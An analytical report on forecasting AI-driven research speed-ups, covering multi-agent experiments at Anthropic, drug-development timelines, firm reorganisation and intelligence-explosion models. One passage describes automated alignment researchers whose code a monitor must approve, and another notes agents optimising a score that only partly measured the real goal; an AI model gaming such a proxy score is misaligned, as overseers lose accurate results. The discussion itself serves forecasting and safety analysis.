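Nine agents worked 800 of the 1,080 hours available to them in five days. One agent working without a break would have needed 33 days to work 800 hours. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours over seven days, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents cost about $22 an hour, including the cost of training models, which is cheap for a laboratory that wants an answer within a week.

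The result doesn't show how much the agents gained from sharing their findings. A single agent working for 800 hours, or nine agents that couldn't see each other's results, might have made most of the same progress. The agents also had an easier coordination problem than most research teams. Anthropic notes that people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric, while the agents designed every experiment. With an automatic score, agents can try several ideas and compare the results without having to agree on which is best.

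The experiments used small models, with about 4 billion parameters for the strong one and 0.5 billion for its supervisor. When Anthropic tried the winning method on Claude Sonnet, one of its commercial models, the improvement was not statistically significant, according to gentic.news. This may be unrelated to how the agents worked together, but it means the method did not complete the innovation cycle. The agents had optimised a score that only partly measured what Anthropic needed.

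A follow-up from August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), organises the work more carefully. Four agents first write a shared survey of earlier methods. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then read the survey and a leaderboard, and each proposes a method in a short paper. A monitor has to approve the code before the agent trains a model with it, and a separate evaluator scores the result. Each round starts in a fresh session, so the team's findings are in the shared records rather than in any one agent's memory. The agents stop after 48 hours, or sooner if progress stalls. Anthropic explains that they again work towards scores on existing benchmarks.

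### Which research work the evidence covers

Most of these experiments compare a team of agents with a single agent. They show that ordinary agent teams can waste a lot of effort, but human teams do too. None of the experiments gives the same project to a team of people and a team of agents and compares how much time each loses to coordination, so they don't show which kind of team wastes more.

The evidence is strongest for searches that divide into separate attempts with an automatic score, such as finding a better training method on a small model. Agents probably coordinate these searches with less effort than people do, because a leaderboard and a shared record replace most of the meetings. For code whose parts depend on each other, a single agent is often better than a team, unless the team has clear priorities and someone responsible for the whole. Better models have not reliably changed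 this, but the newest models in the studies of coding and shared resources, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, are older than the Astra models OpenAI now uses.

In the example firm, this evidence mainly covers building, running experiments and analysing results, which take 65 of the 100 days. The agents at Anthropic also designed their own experiments, so the evidence covers some of the 10 days of design too. It hardly covers the 15 days the firm spends deciding what to pursue, because people chose the goal in every experiment. The budget scenarios are the closest to that kind of decision, but the user's message made each job's importance clear, whereas a research director has to compare ideas whose value nobody knows yet. The evidence also doesn't cover most of the 10 days for communicating and integrating the result, when a method that did best on a small model may turn out not to work.

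## Applying the estimate to firms outside AI

Most research and development takes place outside AI laboratories, in companies that make products such as medicines, chips and cars. These companies can buy agents nearly as good as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic use, but their innovation may not speed up as much.

### Why AI laboratories are a favourable case

An AI laboratory does most of its research in software. An agent can write a new training method and try it on a small model without any physical work, and an automatic benchmark often scores the result within hours. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), the Google economist Mihai Codreanu says that computational fields can complete the whole research loop on a computer, although they still need computing power, affordable simulations and good data.

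Staff at an AI laboratory also build the AI tools they use. If Claude keeps failing at some part of Anthropic's research, the people who notice can train the next version to do better, and they get to use that version before any customer does. A car maker with a similar problem has to wait for its AI supplier to decide to work on it.

Ordinary software companies don't need physical tests either, yet they have gained much less than the laboratories. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, making use of differences in when the firms adopted AI coding tools. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The firm finished at most 12% more software tasks, and possibly no more than before. Reviews took longer and drew more comments,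 and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. The 30% average includes engineers who hardly used the tools, which helps explain why it is so far below the eightfold rise at Anthropic.

For a firm that makes physical products, a forecaster can keep the formulas but has to add steps to the cycle. These are typical examples:

| What to add | Drug company | Chip designer | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
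| Physical tests | Studies in animals and people | Test chips, which take months to make | Prototypes and wear tests |
| Regulators | Approval of trials and medicines | Safety rules for chips in cars or aircraft | Product safety rules |
| Suppliers | Clinics that recruit patients | The factory that makes the chips | Makers of parts and tools |
| Customers | Doctors, insurers and patients | Companies that design devices around the chip | Buyers and dealers |
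| Older procedures | Paperwork for each trial | Sign-offs before production | Production lines built for the old product |

Suppose the example firm needs another 60 working days for a supplier to make and test a prototype. Its original cycle then takes 160 days instead of 100. If agents make design, coding and analysis ten times faster, the cycle falls to 119.5 days, a speed-up of 1.34 instead of 1.68.

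De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, point out that customers can't describe what they want from a kind of product they have never seen, so a firm may still have to watch them use it. It is also hard to simulate how a new product spreads from one group of buyers to another, because errors about individual buyers grow as the simulated buyers influence each other.

 

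However, not all of the added steps are fixed, because AI can sometimes make a physical test unnecessary by predicting its result. A forecaster should therefore ask how many tests a project will still need, as well as how long each one takes.

### More ideas than scientists can test

The best evidence on how this works in science comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The study combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The surveyed researchers reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, and they put most of that time into more research.

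Someone who saves seven hours in a 40-hour week does 40 hours' work in 33, a labour uplift of about 1.2. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu's figure that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI output. If checking time hasn't already been subtracted from the seven hours, spending exactly a quarter of them on checking reduces the uplift to about 1.15.

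The extra ideas also have to wait to be tested. Hall reports that 41% of the researchers had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. These figures are self-reported, and the participants came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

A growing backlog can still be useful if scientists pick the best ideas from it. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. Choosing well gets harder as the backlog grows. De Freitas and colleagues warn that people judging many ideas fall back on rules of thumb that count against novel ideas, and that fluent AI writing can make a weak idea look strong. About half of the surveyed researchers said that AI encouraged safer projects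 in their own work.

Industry may see the same shift. In *From Replacement to Orchestration*, the head of the innovation office at ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, predicts that agents will test millions of hypotheses in parallel and that the bottleneck will move "from thinking to validating". This is the expectation of one manager, who is also a co-author of the paper.

### Drug development as a worked example

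Drug development has long physical tests, a strict regulator and well-documented durations. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives average durations from earlier research. Discovery, finding a target in the body and a molecule that acts on it, takes 4.5 years. Preclinical testing takes 1 year. The three phases of trials in people take 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 years, and the period from the application for approval to launch takes another 1.5 years. The total is 13.5 years.

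If discovery alone becomes ten times faster, it takes 0.45 years and the total falls to 9.45. The company saves about four years, but the speed-up is only 1.43. Other changes give these results:

| Change | Total in years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | – |
| Discovery and preclinical testing twice as fast | 10.75 | 1.26 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 9.45 | 1.43 |
| Discovery instant | 9.0 | 1.50 |
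| Trials twice as fast | 10.25 | 1.32 |
| Application to launch instant | 12.0 | 1.13 |
| Discovery ten times faster and trials twice as fast | 6.2 | 2.18 |

The table also shows that the regulator's review is a small part of the total, although the evidence regulators require affects the length of trials too.

Trials may now take longer than these averages suggest. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025. If that includes the regulator's review, the whole process takes 15.5 years, and a tenfold speed-up in discovery would make it only 1.35 times as fast. Expedited routes for urgent medicines save little time. According to AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, the median development time in the most recent period was slightly shorter for drugs on the standard US route (9.22 years) than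 for those on expedited routes. The more urgent drugs may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that expedited routes slow development.

Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) reports that top scientists at several of the largest drug companies say AI has cut the time to produce new molecules and move them into trials by as much as half. That corresponds at best to the second row of the table, and drug companies haven't reported a tenfold speed-up in discovery. *Artificial intelligence integration in the drug lifecycle and in regulatory science* describes a well-known molecule, designed with AI, that did better. It went from the discovery of its target to a preclinical candidate in 18 months, about a third of the average time for discovery.

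Novo Nordisk's figures show how a large speed-up in one task can speed up the whole process only slightly. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *十年磨一药被砍到两年，制药业迎来AI风暴* that the company used to go through about eight rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule, at eight weeks each. With AI it needs three rounds of four weeks. The work falls from about 64 weeks to 12, which makes it about 5.3 times as fast. This saves about one year, so a 13.5-year process becomes about 1.08 times as fast.

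AI can shorten trials too, but less predictably. Sanofi says AI let it skip a dose-selection study for an asthma drug, which saved at least a year. IQVIA lists patient enrolment, trial length and the gaps between trials among the main delays. During these gaps, a company may be analysing results, planning the next trial or waiting for a decision, and agents can help with much of that. Removing two six-month gaps would save as much time as Novo Nordisk saved in its design rounds.

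Other parts of a trial depend on the human body. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* notes that disability, organ failure and death take a long time to measure, and that a treatment for ageing might need decades of follow-up. The essay adds, in a passage that Marginal Revolution (2026) quotes, that AI needs rich data from people to design good drugs. Slow trials can therefore hold back discovery as well.

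Faster discovery could still help a company by raising its throughput. Nearly nine in ten drugs fail in trials, according to industry figures that 凤凰网 cites. If better candidates raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, though each would take as long as before. It is too early to know whether this will happen. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists no AI-discovered drug with full US approval as of October 2026, and gives early 2027 as the expected date of the first decision on a leading candidate. Whether that candidate counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because its developer also relied on physics simulations.

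### Finding out where AI fits

A company may also gain little because it uses AI for the wrong parts of its work. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested this in a field experiment with 515 young, fast-growing companies on a start-up programme run by the business school INSEAD.

In the experiment described in Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, all the firms received about $25,000 in credits and tools and attended three hours of technical training a week. Only the content of a weekly one-hour workshop differed. The 260 control firms learned about general entrepreneurship, such as how to define their customers. The 255 treated firms studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI. At one of these companies, a single product manager released new features without an engineering team. Another had automated all eight steps of collecting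 payments from customers.

The treated firms found 2.7 more uses for AI than the control group, an increase of 44%, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Revenue gains were largest among the most successful firms, so a typical firm's revenue probably rose by less.

The 12% is more useful than the revenue figure for estimating the pace of innovation. It came from internal work, such as building products and financial models. The number of external tasks, such as talking to customers and pitching to investors, did not change. Both groups had AI, so the 12% measures only the benefit of learning where to use it, on top of whatever the tools already contributed.

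The experiment is strong evidence that access to AI and technical skill are not enough, but it can't show exactly why the workshops helped. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the trial's registration, describes a treatment that combines knowledge about AI with encouragement to use it. The treated firms also sought 39.5% less outside capital, which may partly reflect a case study about a company that had put off raising money. All the results come from about ten weeks in small firms whose founders could change almost anything.

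Some firms can let a supplier do the searching. In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied small sellers on a Chinese shopping platform that had built ready-made AI tools into its software. Adopting the tools raised a seller's monthly sales by 51.6%. These sellers do similar work, so one set of tools suits many of them. A research department with its own equipment and data formats is harder to serve this way.

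### How long reorganisation takes

The usual comparison for this kind of delay is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920, and the large productivity gains came in the following decade.

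At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But the old buildings and engines still worked, and it rarely paid to scrap them early.

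Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why such a change can look like a failure at first. Firms spend time and money on new procedures and training, but official statistics mostly don't count the result as an investment. Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and 20 of them spend a year redesigning the work. Output falls to 80, so measured productivity falls by 20%, although the factory now has a better process. If all 100 workers then make 130 units the next year, productivity rises to 30% above its original level. A forecaster who sees only the first year can't tell this factory from one whose redesign has failed.

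American manufacturers have had a similar experience with AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found, using census data for 2017 and 2021, that industrial AI reduced productivity and profits in the short run but raised them later. Firms also held more half-finished goods, the physical equivalent of code waiting for review. Older firms lost the most and, according to MIT Sloan, struggled to keep up basic practices such as monitoring production targets. The data predate today's AI agents, so they are better evidence of how firms adjust than of how long adjustment will take now.

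Some of David's causes of delay hardly apply to AI. A company can rent agents by the hour and run them from the computers it already has, so it doesn't have to wait for old machines to wear out. This advantage disappears when the research requires physical experiments. The Stanford scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive, and that they mostly handle some kinds of chemistry experiment. Work with animals is much harder to automate.

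Existing roles and rules are a more lasting obstacle. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Before a company starts, it usually has to gather information, get security and legal approval and run a small trial. Chen and Stratton note that this process takes much longer at some firms than at others.

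The speed at which AI changes also causes delay. A company that spends a year designing a workflow in which people check every step may find that the next model makes most of the checks unnecessary, so some managers will reasonably wait. But agents, unlike electric motors, can do part of the reorganising, for example by rewriting old software or documenting unwritten procedures. A delay of forty years therefore seems very unlikely. A few years seems plausible for desk-based research in a large company, but nobody has measured it.

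### Whether new firms avoid the delay

A new company has no old procedures to replace. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared American start-ups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI-native firms were 25% smaller, their shares of managers and entry-level staff were about 15% lower, and their hierarchies were half a level flatter. Investors valued them about as highly as the other start-ups, or a third more per employee. But valuations reflect what investors expect and don't show that these firms release new products faster.

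New firms also lack the decades of experience and data that old firms have. Scientists at the large drug companies say these give them an advantage over newcomers such as Anthropic, which has opened its own laboratory. They have an interest in saying so, but data clearly matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the clearest scientific breakthroughs with AI tend to come in fields with strong existing data, such as structural biology. Novo Nordisk and Sanofi have said they won't give Anthropic their proprietary data to train its models, according to 凤凰网.

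Starting a new company does not shorten clinical trials either. If a drug company founded at the end of 2026 discovered its first medicine in under six months, and every later step took the average time, it would launch the medicine in 2036.

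## Building a forecast and checking it

The example firm's innovation cycle takes 100 working days without agents. If agents make design, building and analysis ten times faster, those phases shrink from 45 days to 4.5. The forecast then depends on the other 55 days, of which 30 are spent running experiments and 25 are spent deciding what to do and communicating and integrating the result.

| Deciding, communicating and integrating | Running experiments | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
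|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days, as before | 30 days | 59.5 days | 1.68 |
| 2.5 days (ten times faster) | 30 days | 37 days | 2.7 |
| 37.5 days (half as long again) | 30 days | 72 days | 1.39 |
| 65.5 days (about 2.6 times as long) | 30 days | 100 days | 1 |
| 25 days, as before | 15 days | 44.5 days | 2.25 |
| 2.5 days (ten times faster) | 15 days | 22 days | 4.5 |

The assumption about the 25 days spent deciding and communicating matters most. With experiments taking 30 days, the speed-up is 1.39 if deciding and communicating take 50% longer, and 2.7 if they become ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, making the agents even faster at coding would add little.

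Once the firm decides and communicates quickly, experiments take 30 of the remaining 37 days. Halving that time, for example by using simulations to weed out weak ideas, raises the speed-up from 2.7 to 4.5. In a firm that still decides slowly, the same change raises the speed-up only from 1.68 to 2.25.

Cutting the 25 days to 2.5 would be hard, because if each project needs two days of people's attention, only half a day of waiting could remain. An increase by half is easier to imagine, since a review team working near capacity can add more than the 12.5 days this would take. An increase of 2.6 times probably wouldn't last, because managers could get the old cycle back by using fewer agents. They might accept it if the firm finished many more projects, but then throughput would have risen without any improvement in cycle time.

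A forecaster who is unsure which case will occur can give each a probability. If she gives 25% to the 37-day cycle, 50% to the 59.5-day cycle and 25% to the 72-day cycle, the average cycle is 57 days, a speed-up of 1.75. The average of the three speed-ups is higher, at 1.86, but the average cycle is the better guide to how long a series of dependent projects will take. Publishing all three cases with their probabilities is clearer still, because a single average hides the disagreement about coordination.

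### Counting the same loss twice

The most common mistake in combining the steps is to count the same loss twice. Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers. With a parallelisation penalty of λ = 0.75, they count as 5.6 times as many. A forecaster who then cuts this figure to 4.5 because staff spend a fifth of their time in meetings is deducting a loss that λ already includes.

The second deduction is wrong if the penalty comes from data on human organisations, because the people in those organisations also spent time coordinating. If they always spent a fifth of their time on it, the loss reduced output by the same proportion before and after the expansion, so it cancels out of the comparison. If they spent more time on it as the organisations grew, the extra loss has already lowered the estimate of λ.

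Experiments can also be counted twice. The example firm's speed-up of 1.68 already assumes that experiments take as long as before. A forecaster who then takes the square root, on the grounds that labour is only half of what research needs, adjusts for experiments again and gets 1.3.

What a forecaster may still deduct depends on the starting figure:

| Starting figure | Losses it already includes | Losses that may still need a deduction |
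|---|---|---|
| Task speed-up | Delays within the task | Other tasks, waiting, experiments and integration |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Usually the person's own meetings and checking | Waiting for other people, and limited experiment compute |
| Research equation with a penalty from human data | Duplicated work and normal coordination | Delays that human organisations didn't have |
| Measured progress of a company's models | All present losses | Only losses that will grow |

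A further deduction therefore needs its own reason. One good reason is that human organisations usually added managers and reviewers as they added researchers. A laboratory that adds a million agents keeps the same human reviewers, so work may pile up in a way that the historical data don't reflect. Agents may also work together less well than people do. But if agents share knowledge so easily that they rarely repeat each other's work, a penalty estimated from human data is too heavy, and the forecaster should raise λ.

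### One-off and compounding speed-ups

Automation can raise the pace of research once or keep raising it. A drug company that starts using agents gets a one-off speed-up, because its new medicines don't improve the agents. An AI laboratory can get a compounding speed-up, because the models it develops help with the next round of research.

A laboratory that doubles its pace once and stays there makes six years of progress in three years. If its pace doubles again at the start of each following year, it makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years of progress in those three years. Cotra points out that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation from it implies superintelligence within a year.

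Compounding requires AI to speed up the steps that limit the cycle. If the example firm were an AI laboratory and each new model only made design, building and analysis faster, its speed-up could never exceed 1.82. The speed-up would keep growing only if better models also shortened decisions and experiments.

Fixed delays also slow research more when progress compounds. Suppose a laboratory takes three months to train a model and one month to review it before researchers may use it, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. The laboratory completes three models in a year, so its pace rises 3.4-fold. If the review takes three months, it completes only two models and its pace rises 2.25-fold. The longer review reduces the pace by a third after one year and by more than half after two. With a one-off speed-up, the extra two months of review would only delay one model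 by two months.

Real laboratories have some ways around this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can currently take three months or more, but that companies can keep improving the same model after its main training. More efficient training also shortens the time needed to reach a given level of ability. They have no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

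### What published forecasts assume about organisations

Most published forecasts of an intelligence explosion cover ideas and chips at length but include very little about managers. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson of the research group Forethought ask what would happen if AI did all AI research and the number of chips stayed fixed. They estimate that AI software efficiency has been doubling about every six months. They also find that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, so automated research would keep accelerating.

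Eth and Davidson examine two major obstacles: limited computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each new model. They think companies could plausibly work around both. They don't include approvals and handovers, and their analysis mostly describes what happens if social factors don't slow progress.

In the second Forethought report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) explicitly assume that there are "no further human bottlenecks" once AI has automated the research. In their scenario, a company never pauses for people to understand a result, check its safety or assess the legal risk.

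They also separate the one-off speed-up from the compounding one. They imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much thinking, but their median estimate is that software improves only 8 times as fast at first, with a range from 2 to 32. They think there is about a 60% chance that the pace keeps rising after that.

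| Progress at the recent overall pace | Chance of fitting it into a year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and that computing power stays constant afterwards. Three years of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

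Readers can reasonably lower these figures to account for human approvals, which the scenario leaves out. Suppose the company would make three years of progress in one year, with its pace rising throughout. If it paused for three months during that year, it would lose more than a quarter of that progress, because it would miss the final three months, which would have been the fastest. A general deduction for meetings is harder to justify, because the estimate of 8 rests partly on surveys of AI researchers, whose own estimates of the speed-up may already allow for ordinary coordination.

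*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes faster progress. Davidson and Houlden calculate that it fits about six years of AI progress into the eight months after AI becomes a superhuman coder, and about ten years into thirteen months. Their own model gives a probability of roughly 20% to progress faster than this. The scenario relies heavily on estimates of how long human researchers would take to reach each milestone without AI. Those estimates should include the time people spend coordinating. A forecaster who divides them by a speed-up assumes that coordination speeds up as much as the rest of the work, which is the most optimistic assumption in the example firm's table.

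Several of the scenario's authors had since moved to later dates. In August 2026, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They calculate that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Their new forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, such as a long version of the pause OpenAI imposed on itself in July 2026.

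The paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, whose authors include senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, discusses four kinds of friction:

- diminishing returns, including duplicated work among researchers
- limited computing power and data
- tasks that are hard to automate
- processes that take a long time, such as training runs

Slow human decisions could fall under the last two, but the paper doesn't estimate them. Its main calculation is about r, the ratio λ/β from the research equation. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Earlier research on three areas of AI gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stays in that range and no other bottleneck appears, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half.

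The supplement to the paper gives an example using λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages for the three areas. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. The estimate is conservative in one respect, because it leaves out the sudden jump in pace that full automation might bring.

A λ of 1.40 is a very optimistic figure for organisations. It means that ten times as many researchers count as 25 times as many, so expansion carries no parallelisation penalty and even makes each researcher more productive, which few people who have worked in a growing company would expect. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that rapid growth in computing power may have inflated such estimates of r, because the estimates may credit research labour with improvements that came from more chips.

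The result is sensitive to this number. If λ were slightly below 1.01 and β stayed the same, progress would slow down instead of speeding up. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be unchanged, but the tenfold increase would take about 2.7 years. The data can't rule out either case. The 90% ranges for r extend below 1 in two of the three areas, and in one of them the range runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

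METR and the Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem by asking only about the outcome. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) reports their pilot survey, from which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* took its 18% chance of fitting six years of progress into two. They questioned eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on unrelated questions. The median chance the experts gave to such a speed-up before 2029 was 20%, and the superforecasters' median was 8%.

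The medians rose to 20.5% and 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Experts thought the acceleration was more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

These answers already reflect whatever each person believed about coordination, so coordination costs should not be subtracted from them. The sample was very small, and METR saw signs that participants had understood the questions differently.

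### How earlier expectations for 2026 turned out

No laboratory has fully automated AI research, so forecasts that start from that point can't be scored yet. Expectations for 2026 can already be checked, and several well-informed people expected too small a speedup. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to raise the pace of progress to only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old one in 2026, and that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration. METR's later estimates for Anthropic imply that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, an increase about three to five times as large as Greenblatt expected.

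In *My picture of the present in AI*, from April 2026, Greenblatt estimated that AI was speeding up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall AI progress by only 1.15 or 1.2. He gave a lower overall figure because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms supply perhaps 60% to 80% of all progress.

Cotra and Greenblatt convert labour into progress in much the same way, so their estimates differ mainly because they assume different levels of researcher productivity. Greenblatt's April figure may have been too low, or productivity may have grown quickly over the following six months, when Anthropic's staff got much stronger models. Extra experiment compute could also explain part of the difference.

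The comparison isn't quite fair to Greenblatt, because he was estimating overall progress, while METR measured well-specified tasks at what may be the fastest laboratory. METR also said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its share would be a speed-up of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range.

Other people made errors in the same direction. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Cotra made predictions for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

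These forecasts suggest giving more probability to fast outcomes than the forecasters did at the start of the year. They don't justify multiplying every new forecast by three, because there are only a few of them and the forecasters read each other's work. There is also evidence here against the strongest claims about coordination costs, since Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while its engineers were complaining about a bottleneck in code review. The bottleneck may still have prevented a larger acceleration.

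The METR survey is still open. Its condition would be met if the pace averaged three times that of 2018 to 2024 over two years, for instance by rising steadily from two times to four. A doubling at Anthropic may amount to more than a doubling from the survey's baseline, because METR's assessment uses a later baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Todd, Epoch AI thinks a faster trend began in early 2024. If progress in 2024 and 2025 was already 1.5 times as fast as in the survey's baseline years, a further doubling would make it three times as fast. This comparison is rough, because benchmark scores and the survey's measure of progress are different scales.

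### Signs that would show a forecast wrong

A forecaster should write down her predictions in advance, since almost any result can look like confirmation afterwards. A predicted speed-up of 2.7 for the example firm means that a typical project will take about 37 working days. If, a year later, projects still take 60 days and 25 of those go on deciding and communicating, her assumption about coordination was wrong. If deciding takes only three days but experiments have lengthened to 50 days, she was right about coordination but wrong about computing power.

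Anyone checking the forecast has to count projects by the date they started. A firm that looks only at projects finished in the first 40 days will find that they all took 40 days or less, because the slow ones are still running. It will then report a speed-up that may not exist.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that companies, governments and independent researchers could track. The first four rows of this table use some of them to test forecasts. The last row adds a measure of how long a project waits between steps, which none of the fourteen covers.

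| What to track | Sign that a fast forecast is wrong | Sign that a slow forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed benchmark score | It falls no faster than before, although staff report large gains | It falls much faster for several quarters |
| How researchers divide their time | Meetings and checking AI output take a growing share | That share shrinks while results improve |
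| What agents may do without human approval | The list hardly changes from year to year | Agents may launch large experiments or approve code alone |
| Defects in AI-generated work | More of them reach production as the cycle gets shorter | They stay rare although people check less |
| Working days from proposal to integrated result | Work gets faster, but the waits get longer | The waits shrink too |

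The first metric comes closest to measuring progress, but it doesn't show the cause, because the computing power needed for a given score can fall through better algorithms, better data or larger training runs. It also tracks only how much less computing power companies need for what they can already do, not how good the best models have become.

For the time metric, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest software that recognises what is on a researcher's screen and sorts it into categories such as coding, meetings and reviewing AI output. Staff may object on privacy grounds, and the software would miss an idea someone has on a walk, but it would still help distinguish the 1.39 case from the 2.7 case. If the share of time spent on meetings and review doubles within a year, a forecaster should doubt that coordination is getting easier.

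The list of permissions may give the earliest sign of a change in speed. A company whose rules require a person to approve every large experiment can't make its decisions ten times faster unless that person also works ten times faster. A new rule that lets agents approve small experiments would show up in the list months before it affected the average cycle time. Such a rule is progress only if the work stays sound, so the company should read the list together with the defect figures. It should also treat those figures with care, because existing tests may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones.

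Headcount is a less useful sign of whether research is accelerating than it seems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because people will still do the steps that limit the pace of the rest. A laboratory may therefore keep hiring while its research speeds up.

One suggested question for staff surveys is how much AI will speed up AI progress over the next six months. A company that asks this twice a year can compare each forecast with what happened and learn how far to trust the next one.

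People outside the companies can see much less. They can follow the price of computing power, which Todd expects to rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, though a rush of new customers would also raise it. They can also watch for announcements under the companies' safety policies. Cotra notes that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold of a doubled pace. The company itself judges whether it has crossed the threshold, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it has not.

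To estimate r properly, outsiders would also need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running agents. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such information.

Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads could directly test the sceptics' argument. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027, and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. If the share stays near August's 26%, the forecast of rapid automation is wrong. If the share rises as predicted but Anthropic's models still improve only twice as fast as they did before October 2025, automation has arrived without the expected acceleration, probably because of the remaining slow steps. If the share and the pace of improvement both keep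 rising, the limit that sceptics expect is either higher than they thought or doesn't exist.
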